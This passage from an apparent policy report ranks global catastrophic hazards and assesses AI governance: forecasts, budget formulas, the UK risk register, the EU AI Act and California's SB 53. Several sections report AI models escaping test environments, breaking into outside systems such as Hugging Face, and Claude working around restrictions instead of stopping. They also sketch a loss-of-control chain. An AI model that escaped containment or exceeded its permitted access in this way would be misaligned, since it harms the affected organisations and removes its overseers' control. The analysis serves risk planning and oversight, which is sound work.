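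A sceptic could also argue that METR's time horizons describe tasks that a model completes only half the time. If a takeover needed ten such tasks in a row, the chance of completing all ten would be 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000. A thousand independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 62%. But real attempts would not be independent, because each failure could alert the people trying to stop the next one.

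The accident explanation fits Anthropic's four cases, but not all the others. OpenAI's models were in an environment meant to contain them, and they found a way out that its designers hadn't known about. In the October cases, Claude mostly worked around a restriction when it could have stopped. Accidents can also be hazards without anyone intending harm, as the Chernobyl explosion was. If a misconfigured network is enough for a model to attack a real company, the damage from the next such mistake depends on how capable the model is by then, and models' capabilities are changing quickly.

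This answer supports the first two steps in the chain and makes the third more believable. It doesn't fill the gaps in the fourth and fifth, where the sceptic still has the stronger argument. Willis and colleagues' 2024 conclusion about an AI takeover is therefore out of date on how such a chain might begin, but nobody has yet shown how it would end in hundreds of millions of deaths.

Loss of control should have its own entry, treated much like mirror bacteria, as a hazard that does not yet exist in its dangerous form. The entry should mark which steps toward catastrophe are untested. Those marks would have to change if a model kept running for weeks on machines its developer could not reach, or if a realistic test showed a model getting past the step most likely to stop another hazard from escalating. If far more capable agents worked on open networks for several years and outside auditors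 found no serious incidents, that would be good evidence that loss of control is a less serious hazard.

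## Turning the classification into priorities

Classifying hazards doesn't show which to address first. Stauffer and colleagues conclude that governments "must focus on hazards with the greatest escalation potential", because ordinary risk assessments give more weight to frequent events. But likelihood also matters. A large nuclear war and a large asteroid impact can both escalate, yet Willis and colleagues expect an impact big enough for worldwide devastation only about once in 10 million years.

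### What else a priority depends on

A planner also needs to know how likely the event is, how many people it would kill, how far action could reduce the risk, and how much others are already doing. The first three combine in a simple formula:

expected deaths prevented = chance of the event × deaths if it happens × share of the risk that a measure removes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has £1 billion to spend on one of two hazards, each of which would kill 820 million people. Hazard A has a 4% chance of happening this century, and the money would reduce that chance by a hundredth. Hazard B has a 0.5% chance, and the money would reduce it by a fifth. Spending on A would prevent 0.04 × 820 million × 0.01 = 328,000 expected deaths. Spending on B would prevent 0.005 × 820 million × 0.2 = 820,000, so B takes priority even though A is eight times as likely.

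Existing work affects the last factor because the first measures against a hazard are usually the cheapest. Britain has put about £1 billion behind a new pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion into a network of biosecurity centres, according to Defence Online, so another million there probably buys less than the first million did. By contrast, Stauffer and colleagues found no global fund for extreme volcanic eruptions. But neglect alone isn't a reason to spend. Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent a supereruption, and their ideas for limiting its effects include tents in the stratosphere.

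Likelihood is the hardest part to estimate. Willis and colleagues found estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%, and decided not to focus on probabilities. They recommend detailed plans where the evidence is adequate, and research to reduce the uncertainty elsewhere. Even under this cautious rule, any budget implies a view of likelihood, because a government that spends nothing on a hazard is treating either its chance as negligible or its own efforts as useless. Estimates are better written down, with their dates and methods, so that people can argue with them.

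### The main estimates

The best-known set of estimates comes from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). It is now mainly of historical interest because it is one philosopher's judgement from before the current generation of AI. Two larger exercises followed. The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament had specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, debate and revise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reported new forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts.

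| Estimate | Method and date | Event | From AI | From any cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord | Personal judgement, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 17% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Median after debate, June–October 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% | 9% |
| Tournament, experts | Same | Same | 12% | 20% |
| AI experts, if progress is slow | Median in a survey, May–June 2026 | Same | 2% | Not reported |
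| AI experts, if progress is rapid | Same | Same | 10% | 15% |

One of the tournament's organisers explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that they asked about extinction separately. The gap between the groups was even wider on that question. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%.

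The experts know their subjects, but they are partly self-selected, since people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying one. The superforecasters have proven skill, but only on questions that resolve within a few years. A smaller follow-up asked 22 people from both camps to work through their disagreement about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two sides looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their views the most. Those questions are more useful than an average of the two estimates.

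The 2026 forecasts suggest where experts and superforecasters disagree. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Since superforecasters thought this much smaller event was likely, in 2022 they probably doubted the escalation from dozens of deaths to hundreds of millions, which is also where the chain for loss of control has its largest gaps. The comparison is loose, because the surveys are four years apart and the panels differ. But some forecasters in 2026 gave a similar reason, saying they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could happen.

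The experts' two figures for AI in 2026 also depend on how fast AI improves. "Rapid" means by 2030 AI can match or beat the best people at mental and physical tasks, while "slow" means it remains a capable assistant. A planner who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would get an average of about 6%.

The choice of outcome can reverse a ranking of hazards. Ord gave engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, about 30 times the 1 in 1,000 chance he gave nuclear war. The superforecasters estimated the chance of each hazard killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, and their 4% for nuclear war was five times their 0.8% for engineered pathogens. Part of this difference is real disagreement, but much of it follows from the definitions, because a nuclear famine could kill a tenth of humanity, or far more, and still leave enough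 people to rebuild.

Some surveys rank risks without estimating their probability. Li (2026), in *CAS and SOA Publish 2026 Emerging Risks Survey*, reports that 350 risk managers at insurers and financial companies ranked bad outcomes from AI first among 17 risks. A planner can use this ranking to see what worries the industry, but not to compare the risk from AI with the risk of nuclear war.

### Two figures for volcanoes

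Estimates of volcanic risk can differ widely because they measure different things. Stauffer and colleagues put the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or greater at 1 in 6 per century. Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani, one of those colleagues, used the same figure in a 2022 *Nature* article that urged governments to prepare. Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 per century is for an existential catastrophe caused by a supervolcanic eruption. The two figures differ by a factor of about 1,700, but that gap doesn't show that either estimate is wrong.

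In fact both could be right. The 1 in 6 is the chance that a very large eruption happens, and the 1 in 10,000 is the chance that an eruption causes an existential catastrophe. They agree if about one very large eruption in 1,700 has that result:

1/6 × 1/1,667 ≈ 1/10,000

Anyone who thinks Ord was too optimistic has to dispute the 1 in 1,700 figure. The last magnitude 7 eruption, Tambora in 1815, ruined harvests in Europe and North America but killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Modern trade might make the effects of the next one milder or more severe.

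Other published figures lie between the two because they describe different events. Willis and colleagues estimate that supereruptions, which are about ten times larger again, occur once every 15,000 years, which is about a 1 in 150 chance per century. The superforecasters gave a 1 in 2,000 chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 from any natural cause except disease. Sundaram and Mani cite a 2025 study in which ÓhÉigeartaigh judges the existential potential of natural hazards to be low and that of human-made hazards to be more uncertain.

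The briefing note gives the 1 in 6 just after an estimate that such an eruption could reduce the food intake of 1 to 2.9 billion people, so a hurried reader could mistake this for a 1 in 6 chance of a billion deaths. Ord's total for all existential risks together is also 1 in 6, which adds to the confusion.

Surveys can have the same problem in a less obvious form. In an early question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of the panel would later pick a given scenario, then reported the answers as if they were the probability of that scenario. The institute later corrected its account, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

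### Counting AI once

AI creates a further problem because it can be part of the chain of events for another hazard. Suppose the chances of a global catastrophe this century are as follows, using invented numbers.

- AI systems acting outside human control cause one: 5%.
- An engineered pandemic causes one: 3%. One percentage point of this depends on AI, because the attackers would have failed without it.

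If the two never happen together, the total is 5 + 3 = 8%. AI is involved in 5 + 1 = 6%. Both figures are correct, but an official who adds the 6% for AI from one report to the 3% for pandemics from another will get 9%, which counts the shared percentage point twice.

Now suppose a finance ministry divides £800 million in proportion to risk.

| How officials file the shared point | AI | Engineered pandemics | Apparent total | Money for AI | Money for pandemics |
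| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under pandemics | 5% | 3% | 8% | £500 million | £300 million |
| Under AI | 6% | 2% | 8% | £600 million | £200 million |
| Under both | 6% | 3% | 9% (false) | £533 million | £267 million |

If money is divided in proportion to risk, moving one percentage point from the pandemic entry to the AI entry cuts the pandemic budget by a third, even though no estimate of the danger has changed. This cut would be a mistake, because vaccines and protective equipment would help against the whole 3% risk, however the attackers made the pathogen. Classifying each chain of events by how it starts avoids the cut, as long as the pandemic entry also records that a third of its risk depends on AI. Dividing money in proportion to risk is crude because it ignores what the money can achieve, but many budgets start from something like it.

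The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 forecasts contain a dispute of this kind. The median expert attributes 67% of global catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the older routes as substantial risks in their own right. The first group may have counted AI-assisted pandemics under AI, so adding the institute's figure for AI to a separate estimate for pandemics could count some of the same risk twice.

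### By hazard, by driver or by shared weakness

Even if its calculations are right, a government can organise its effort in three ways. Organising by hazard suits prevention because the measures are so different that inspecting a virus laboratory, for example, does nothing about missiles. Organising this way also gives each hazard a team that understands it. But such teams tend to overlook what their hazards have in common, and each may assume that another is dealing with AI.

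The Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report describes its main risks as mutually reinforcing, which supports organising by driver instead. In the invented example, AI is involved in 6 of the 8 points, which suggests targeting it first, although no single measure affects all six. Stopping a model from helping with pathogens affects one, and keeping AI systems under control affects the other five. Organising by driver is useful when one action covers several hazards, such as testing a model before release for both biological knowledge and hacking skill.

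The third option is to start from a weakness that would make many hazards worse, such as small food reserves. The Rutgers study of nuclear winter used a ration of 1,911 kilocalories a day. Grain has about 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, so one person needs about 200 kg a year, and 820 million people need roughly 163 million tonnes, or 5% to 6% of the world's annual cereal harvest. A one-year reserve would give farmers time to change crops and governments time to restore trade, though it wouldn't cover ten years of cooling. It would have to be stored in the countries that import food, because a halt in trade is one of the main risks it protects against.

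Backup radios with their own power supply would also help after a storm, a cyberattack or a grid failure. Portugal's emergency radio failed in the 2025 blackout. Satellite phones would help in most of these cases too, but are a poor choice for a solar storm, which can disrupt satellites.

Strengthening shared weak points also protects against hazards that nobody has listed, which neither of the other approaches does. But it acts late in the chain of events. Grain and radios can help people after a disaster, but they can't stop a virus or a runaway AI system. Prevention should therefore mostly be organized by hazard, or by driver where one measure addresses several hazards, and preparation for the aftermath should be organized by weak point.

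### Circuit breakers

Stauffer and colleagues also call for "circuit-breaker" actions, which slow or stop a disaster's growth once it has started. They don't give examples, but the chains of events suggest at least one such action for each technological hazard. The table adds engineered pandemics and loss of control to the note's four hazards.

| Hazard | Link to break | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
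| Nuclear weapons | Countries stop selling food, so crop losses become famine | Grain exporters agree in advance to keep selling to countries that can't feed themselves |
| Radiation agents | People breathe or eat radioactive material | Authorities evacuate the worst zones and ban the sale of local milk and crops |
| Infrastructure disruption | A blackout outlasts the fuel for backup generators | Grid operators maintain and test power stations that can restart without outside electricity |
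| Connected devices | Hijacked devices join an attack | Internet providers disconnect infected devices until the owners repair them |
| Engineered pandemics | Sick or frightened workers leave food and power supplies unstaffed | Governments store reusable respirators for those workers |
| Loss of control | An AI system gains computing power outside its developer's reach | Data centres check who is renting large amounts of computing power and can cut a customer off at once |

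These measures differ in reliability. Evacuation has worked before, though radiation would not cause a global catastrophe even without it. The promise to keep trading grain is the most useful, since lost trade causes so many of the deaths in the smaller nuclear wars. But it is also the easiest to break, so it needs grain reserves as a backup.

For AI systems already in use, Willis and colleagues recommend keeping the ability to modify them or roll them back. This only works if the hospital or grain trader using a system can manage without it for a while. Otherwise, switching it off causes the disruption people wanted to avoid, so they will hesitate to do it.

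A breaker can also make things worse. In the Iberian blackout, automatic disconnection helped protect the rest of Europe but drove the collapse inside Spain. Planners therefore have to test breakers together, under conditions that would trigger many of them at once.

### AI in the British risk register

Many governments rank the dangers they face in a national risk register. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of a classified assessment. It contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. Officials score the impact of each from 1 to 5 and estimate its likelihood over two years for attacks and five years for everything else.

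The register covers acute risks, which are sudden events such as a flood or a terrorist attack. The UK government uses a different method to assess chronic risks, which do gradual damage over many years. It classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Its first *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks in seven themes.

The two lists are connected because, whenever officials update the register, the department responsible for an acute risk must give evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, worsen it. The UK government's guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can make faster, more efficient and open to less skilled attackers. This requirement puts the idea of a driver into official practice. It is better than the briefing note's general warning because a named department has to provide the evidence for each risk.

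It does not cover loss of control, which could be sudden. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. In his answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister made no commitment but pointed to a separate AI risk register at the science department, which does include them. The department is therefore assessing the danger, but not on the same chart as pandemics and power cuts, where ministers could compare them.

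Three months after the July edition, the government began preparing for AI as an emergency too. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on responding to serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments usually plan for. Ministers will also consider how organisations should report near misses and whether a current cybersecurity bill should cover loss of control. In effect, Britain now treats AI as both a slow process and a possible sudden event, which is sensible, but the register should show both.

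The register's scales also stop too early for this purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" impact means up to 200 deaths. A national power outage and a pandemic that infects half the population both score 5, the maximum, and so would an event that killed a tenth of the country. Officials also plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which excludes highly unlikely extremes.

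The likelihood scale is just as coarse at the bottom. Its lowest band covers anything under 0.2% over five years, or about 4% per century. The superforecasters' figures for catastrophes from AI and from engineered pathogens would both fall in that band. A government that wants to compare such risks needs a sixth impact level and at least one lower likelihood band.

### Worst cases and common disasters

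One objection is that planning for the worst takes money from dealing with disasters that happen every year. This objection has some force. In the invented example, an 8% chance per century of losing 820 million people comes to about 66 million expected deaths, or 660,000 a year. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, and governments know how to prevent many of those deaths.

That comparison understates the worst cases, because 820 million is only the threshold. It also compares whole problems, whereas the choice between them depends on what the next million pounds would achieve. Still, a poor country with dangerous roads and no flood warnings has good reason to start with those problems.

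Stauffer and colleagues reply that a focus on realistic worst cases "increases resilience to all disasters, including the most likely ones". This is true of only some measures. A tested hospital generator saves lives after an ordinary storm as well as a solar storm, and disease surveillance finds measles as well as engineered viruses. But deflecting an asteroid does not help with any other disaster, and neither does most work on keeping advanced AI systems under control.

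A planner can fund the two kinds of measures separately. Generators, radios and disease surveillance can compete for the ordinary disaster budget on their value in a normal year, and they also protect against a catastrophe at little extra cost. Measures that only matter in the worst case need their own budget, because otherwise flood defences would take priority every year over something like an agreement on grain exports after a nuclear war.

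## Assigning responsibility for each hazard

Money for worst cases does little good unless someone is responsible for spending it. Nobody is in charge of negotiating an agreement on grain exports after a nuclear war, for example. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) surveyed international responsibilities for each hazard as of 2019 and found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophes or coordinate the response to them.

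### Rules for the older technological hazards

| Hazard | Main rules and bodies | What they can compel | What they leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), UN Security Council | Inspections of civil nuclear sites, sanctions | Disarmament in practice, famine after a war |
| Radiation agents | IAEA conventions, national nuclear regulators | Reactor shutdowns, warnings to other countries after an accident | Binding worldwide safety standards |
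| Engineered pandemics | Biological Weapons Convention, International Health Regulations, research funders | A ban on weapons, reports of outbreaks | Weapons inspections, many laboratory accidents |
| Infrastructure disruption | National and EU regulators | Reliability standards, incident reports, fines | A failure on several continents at once |
| Cyberattack and connected devices | National and EU laws, voluntary UN norms | Security measures by operators and manufacturers | Attacks by states |

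The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits them to disarm, while its other members promise not to build nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors check civil nuclear sites. The Security Council can punish countries that break the rules, but Sundaram and Mani point out that it has enforced the limits on the spread of weapons and not the duty to disarm. The five recognised nuclear states are the Council's permanent members, and each can veto its decisions. India, Pakistan and Israel remain outside the treaty, and North Korea left it. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

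All these rules aim to prevent a war. Rhodes and Kemp found very little international planning for the aftermath, which would be left to general disaster arrangements that the war might have wrecked. In the Rutgers scenarios, hunger kills far more people than the explosions do, so the treaties do not cover the period when most people would die.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents made for hostile purposes. Because the ban depends on purpose, it would cover a weapon made from mirror bacteria, which do not exist. But the convention has no inspectors. Its support office had three staff in 2019, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 and a budget of around €70 million. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council. In 2022, Russia became the first to do so, accusing the United States and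 Ukraine, and the Council rejected its draft resolution largely for lack of evidence.

Accidents in peaceful laboratories fall outside the convention, and national regulators and research funders cover them unevenly. The International Health Regulations require governments to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO cannot enforce this duty, and countries can ignore the recommendations it makes after declaring an international emergency.

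Rhodes and Kemp found "essentially no governance" of cyberwarfare at the international level. That is slightly too harsh, because in 2015 the UN General Assembly called on countries to follow voluntary norms, including one against damaging each other's critical infrastructure. National and regional rules are much stronger. The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators of essential services to warn the authorities within 24 hours of a serious cyber incident, and those that break the rules risk fines of €10 million or more. Britain has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices since 2024. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will impose security requirements on makers of connected products from December 2027.

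Each of these regulators is responsible for its own territory. A software fault or attack that wrecks equipment on several continents is the only hazard here that needs a separate entry, and it could start in a product that all of them had allowed.

### Weak points without an owner

Rhodes and Kemp judge that governance of vulnerabilities and drivers is far less developed than governance of hazards. Their own survey has the same imbalance, covering eight hazards but only two drivers, inequality and ecological collapse, which they chose from research on why past civilisations fell. The survey does not cover food reserves or spare transformers.

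Grain exports are a weak point for which nobody is responsible. World trade rules generally forbid export bans, except for temporary bans that relieve a critical food shortage at home. This exception is reasonable when one country has a bad harvest, but after a nuclear war every exporter could use it at once, and the importing countries would starve without anyone having broken a rule. Governments would have to agree in advance to limit the exception, but the trade officials who could negotiate a limit do not usually plan for nuclear winter.

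### The ten governance challenges

Stauffer and colleagues match each characteristic of their escalating hazards with a weakness in how governments manage risk, and illustrate it with a smaller disaster.

| Challenge | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inadequate preparedness | Planning starts after the crisis does | West African Ebola outbreak, 2014–2016 |
| Limited geographical reach | Each country acts within its own borders | COVID-19 |
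| Ineffective coordination | Agencies and companies do not share information | Fukushima, 2011 |
| Systemic rigidity | Officials keep to old policies as conditions change | Financial crisis, 2007–2008 |
| Overwhelmed capacities | The disaster exceeds what services can handle | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 |
| Fragile cooperation | Rivalry prevents joint action | Cold War |
| Uncertainty management | Officials misjudge the scale of the problem | Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 |
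| Shared responsibility | Nobody has a clear role | European migrant crisis, 2015–2016 |
| Pace mismatch | Technology changes faster than the rules | H5N1 experiments, 2011 |
| Lack of anticipation | Planners look only at familiar threats | Chernobyl, 1986 |

The last three matter most for technology. The EU's AI Act is a better example of a pace mismatch than the H5N1 experiments, whose risks the funder could have reviewed in advance. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They adopted the law in June 2024, but the Commission could enforce those rules only from August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law. To address this problem, California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires the state's technology department to recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether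 to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers.

Chernobyl is an odd example of a lack of anticipation, because engineers at another Soviet plant had noticed in 1983 that inserting the control rods in this type of reactor could briefly raise its power. The people who received the warning did not fix the fault in time. For AI, this suggests that a good system for reporting near misses may be more useful than another exercise in imagining the future.

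Sharing responsibility is hardest when a hazard starts in one country and harms others. Asteroid specialists have dealt with this problem better than most. One international network tracks asteroids, another plans missions to deflect them, and a 1% chance of impact triggers a response. The asteroid 2024 YR4, discovered in late December 2024, passed that level in January 2025. According to Sundaram and Mani, the tracking network then informed governments and organised more observations, which had ruled out the danger by April 2025. This arrangement is easier for asteroids because nobody makes them or profits from them. Governments have not agreed on a comparable trigger for AI, such as a model that keeps running on machines its developer cannot reach.

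### The EU's rules for AI

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that is specific to highly capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale.

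That last condition is the closest thing in AI law to escalation potential. But the definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and because the risk must be specific to highly capable models, it probably leaves out the risk from hospitals and grain traders depending too heavily on mediocre ones. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official page on classifying models, makes high-impact capabilities the main test. The law presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

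The Commission published a voluntary code of practice for developers on 10 July 2025, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* records. The code names four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control

A planner can easily transfer this list to a national one because the two largely match. The main exception is manipulation, which is mostly a vulnerability because people who cannot tell truth from fiction respond badly to any emergency.

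Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, and restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The first major test concerns the OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other organisations' systems. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could decide in December or January. The Commission had already sent each company two requests for information. The second asked for the number of incidents, how many affected the EU, and how the company had changed its risk assessments. Both companies replied, but a spokesman refused to publish the number of incidents. The Commission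 has not found either company in breach.

The companies could argue that the law does not apply to research and testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks it clearly does not. A Commission official told Euronews that the law does apply once a model escapes a test and affects the EU market, and that this escape did because the hacked platform, Hugging Face, serves EU customers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also reports that lawyers dispute the law's reach. If the official is right, the Commission can punish an escape but may have little say over the testing conditions that allowed it, which are the most useful thing to regulate when the hazard is loss of control.

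### State laws, the UN and China

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls California's SB 53 the first law of its kind in the United States. It took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of that size.

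Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in doing so materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Under these definitions, Anthropic probably did not have to report any of the break-ins it disclosed in 2026. The law therefore does not require developers to report the near misses that would be most useful to learn from.

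New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after the legislature had agreed to amendments that would bring it closer to California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares California's law with an earlier version of the New York bill, which covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. That is harder to show than California's "foreseeable and material risk".

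The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025: a scientific panel of 40 experts that summarises the evidence, and a global dialogue in which governments discuss it. Sundaram and Mani cite a review by Maas and Villalobos that sorts proposals for international AI institutions into seven types. The panel fits the first type, which builds scientific consensus, and the dialogue fits the second, which builds political consensus. Neither body can enforce standards or respond to emergencies, which are the functions of two other types.

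China's economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The plan is not yet binding, but such rules could matter a great deal because neither the EU nor an American state can inspect a model that a Chinese company uses only in China.

Almost none of these rules cover military AI. The EU law exempts military and national security uses, SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the UN panel covers only civilian AI. Limits on the use of AI in nuclear warning and advice therefore still depend on political promises.

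### Fifty deaths and 820 million

For a risk to count as catastrophic under SB 53, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The harm must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary wrongly lists these as alternatives to the death toll.

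For comparison, *A safe governance space for humanity* (Fisher and Sandberg, 2022) uses a middle level for global catastrophic risk, which is harm to tens of millions of people or a cost of trillions of dollars.

| Source | Threshold | 820 million deaths is larger by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, for reporting a serious incident | One death, among other harms | 820 million |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | 16.4 million |
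| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | 8.2 million |
| Fisher and Sandberg | Tens of millions of people harmed, or trillions of dollars | Not comparable, since most of those harmed may survive |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths, or $10 trillion | 82 |

The threshold of 50 in SB 53 has no scientific basis. A California Assembly analysis shows that an earlier draft set it at 100. But legislators have good reasons to set the threshold far below the level of a global catastrophe, whatever the exact number.

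Timing is one problem with a law that applies only once a hazard has killed 820 million people, because by then it would be too late to prevent the catastrophe. If the deaths from a contagious disease started at 50 and doubled every week, they would reach about 839 million in 24 weeks. No real epidemic grows so steadily, but the death toll from anything that spreads by itself may go from small to global within months.

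Small disasters are also easier for courts to judge. A prosecutor could show that a developer ignored a foreseeable risk of 60 deaths, perhaps by pointing to similar accidents, but could not show the same for 820 million deaths, because no such event has ever happened. A rule against small disasters also often controls the same step as a rule against large ones would. A developer that stops its model from helping to make a pathogen blocks that route to an outbreak, whether it would have killed 60 people or 60 million.

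The drawback of a low threshold is that it puts very different dangers in the same class. A developer could satisfy SB 53 by working mainly on frequent harms that never spread, such as large thefts. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up over years. Legislators could fix much of this by keeping the threshold and requiring developers to state in each risk assessment whether the harm could spread or continue after the first incident.

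### Losses without a label

Because the UN hazard list has no entry for AI, national databases of disaster losses will record an AI failure only under its effects, such as a blackout. A ministry that plans from the list will also overlook AI as a cause, so its blackout plan will assume that engineers can trust their control systems.

A new entry for AI would solve only part of this problem. When AI worsens another hazard, the loss should be recorded under that hazard, with an extra field for the step at which AI was involved. Near misses need a separate register, because a loss database contains only events that caused losses. California will start something similar in January 2027, when its Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly anonymised summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. The first summary may be very short because the law's definitions are narrow.

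### After the Sendai Framework

The Sendai Framework, on which this reporting is based, runs until 2030. In its draft paper *Accelerating the Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2026), the international research programme IRDR expects governments to start negotiating a successor in 2027. The paper reports clear progress on only three of the framework's seven targets, and damage to critical infrastructure is not one of them. The framework has had some success, though. Disaster deaths fell by half between 2005–2014 and 2014–2023, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *8th Session of the Global Platform for Disaster Risk Reduction (GPDRR2025)* (2025).

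The successor could call for governments to report on technological hazards, which almost none did in the 2023 midterm review. It could also set a target for worst cases, such as a tested national plan for the loss of food imports, and call for countries to record AI's role in disaster losses.

The new text will probably be no more binding than the old one, and IRDR expects it to need broad political consensus. Governments that disagree about AI could delay the whole agreement over a paragraph on loss of control. If the successor also lasts 15 years, it will still be in use in 2045, and any description of AI in it will soon be out of date. Negotiators would do better to agree on a general duty to cover emerging technologies and leave the details to the hazard list, which specialists can revise every few years without a new treaty conference.

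### Who should lead

Stauffer and colleagues think that central government will probably have to deal with global catastrophic risks, because disaster agencies already have enough to do. Central government can also give orders to several ministries at once. An AI regulator has powers that no disaster agency has, such as inspecting a model or taking it off the market. Disaster specialists may also know little about the technology. UNDRR held an online meeting on what the 2023 note means for governance, but none of the speakers listed in UNDRR's *Global Risk Dialogue* came from an AI regulator or a technology ministry.

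Disaster agencies have advantages too. They keep staff on duty day and night, and they practise. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency and NASA have run five exercises on an asteroid impact. Disaster agencies also have no stake in promoting AI, unlike many technology ministries. Fukushima showed the danger of letting the same authorities promote an industry and supervise it. California's SB 53 assigns the state's disaster agency to receive reports on AI incidents, but the attorney general has to bring any case for penalties, and the law gives neither office the power to withdraw a model.

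The two sides are mostly talking about different stages of a disaster, so a government can divide the work by stage.

| Hazard | Lead on prevention | Lead on response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | Head of government and foreign ministry | Disaster agency, with the food and trade ministries |
| Engineered pandemics | Research funders and laboratory regulators | Health ministry |
| Infrastructure failure and cyberattack | Energy, telecoms and cybersecurity regulators | Disaster agency and the operators |
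| Loss of control | AI regulator | Cybersecurity agency, then the disaster agency if essential services fail |

One senior official in central government should be responsible for the whole list and decide who takes charge when an event fits two of the hazards on it. That official should also make the offices practise together. A good first exercise would simulate an AI agent that has broken into a power company's network, because the AI regulator, the cybersecurity agency and the disaster agency could each reasonably assume that one of the others was in charge.
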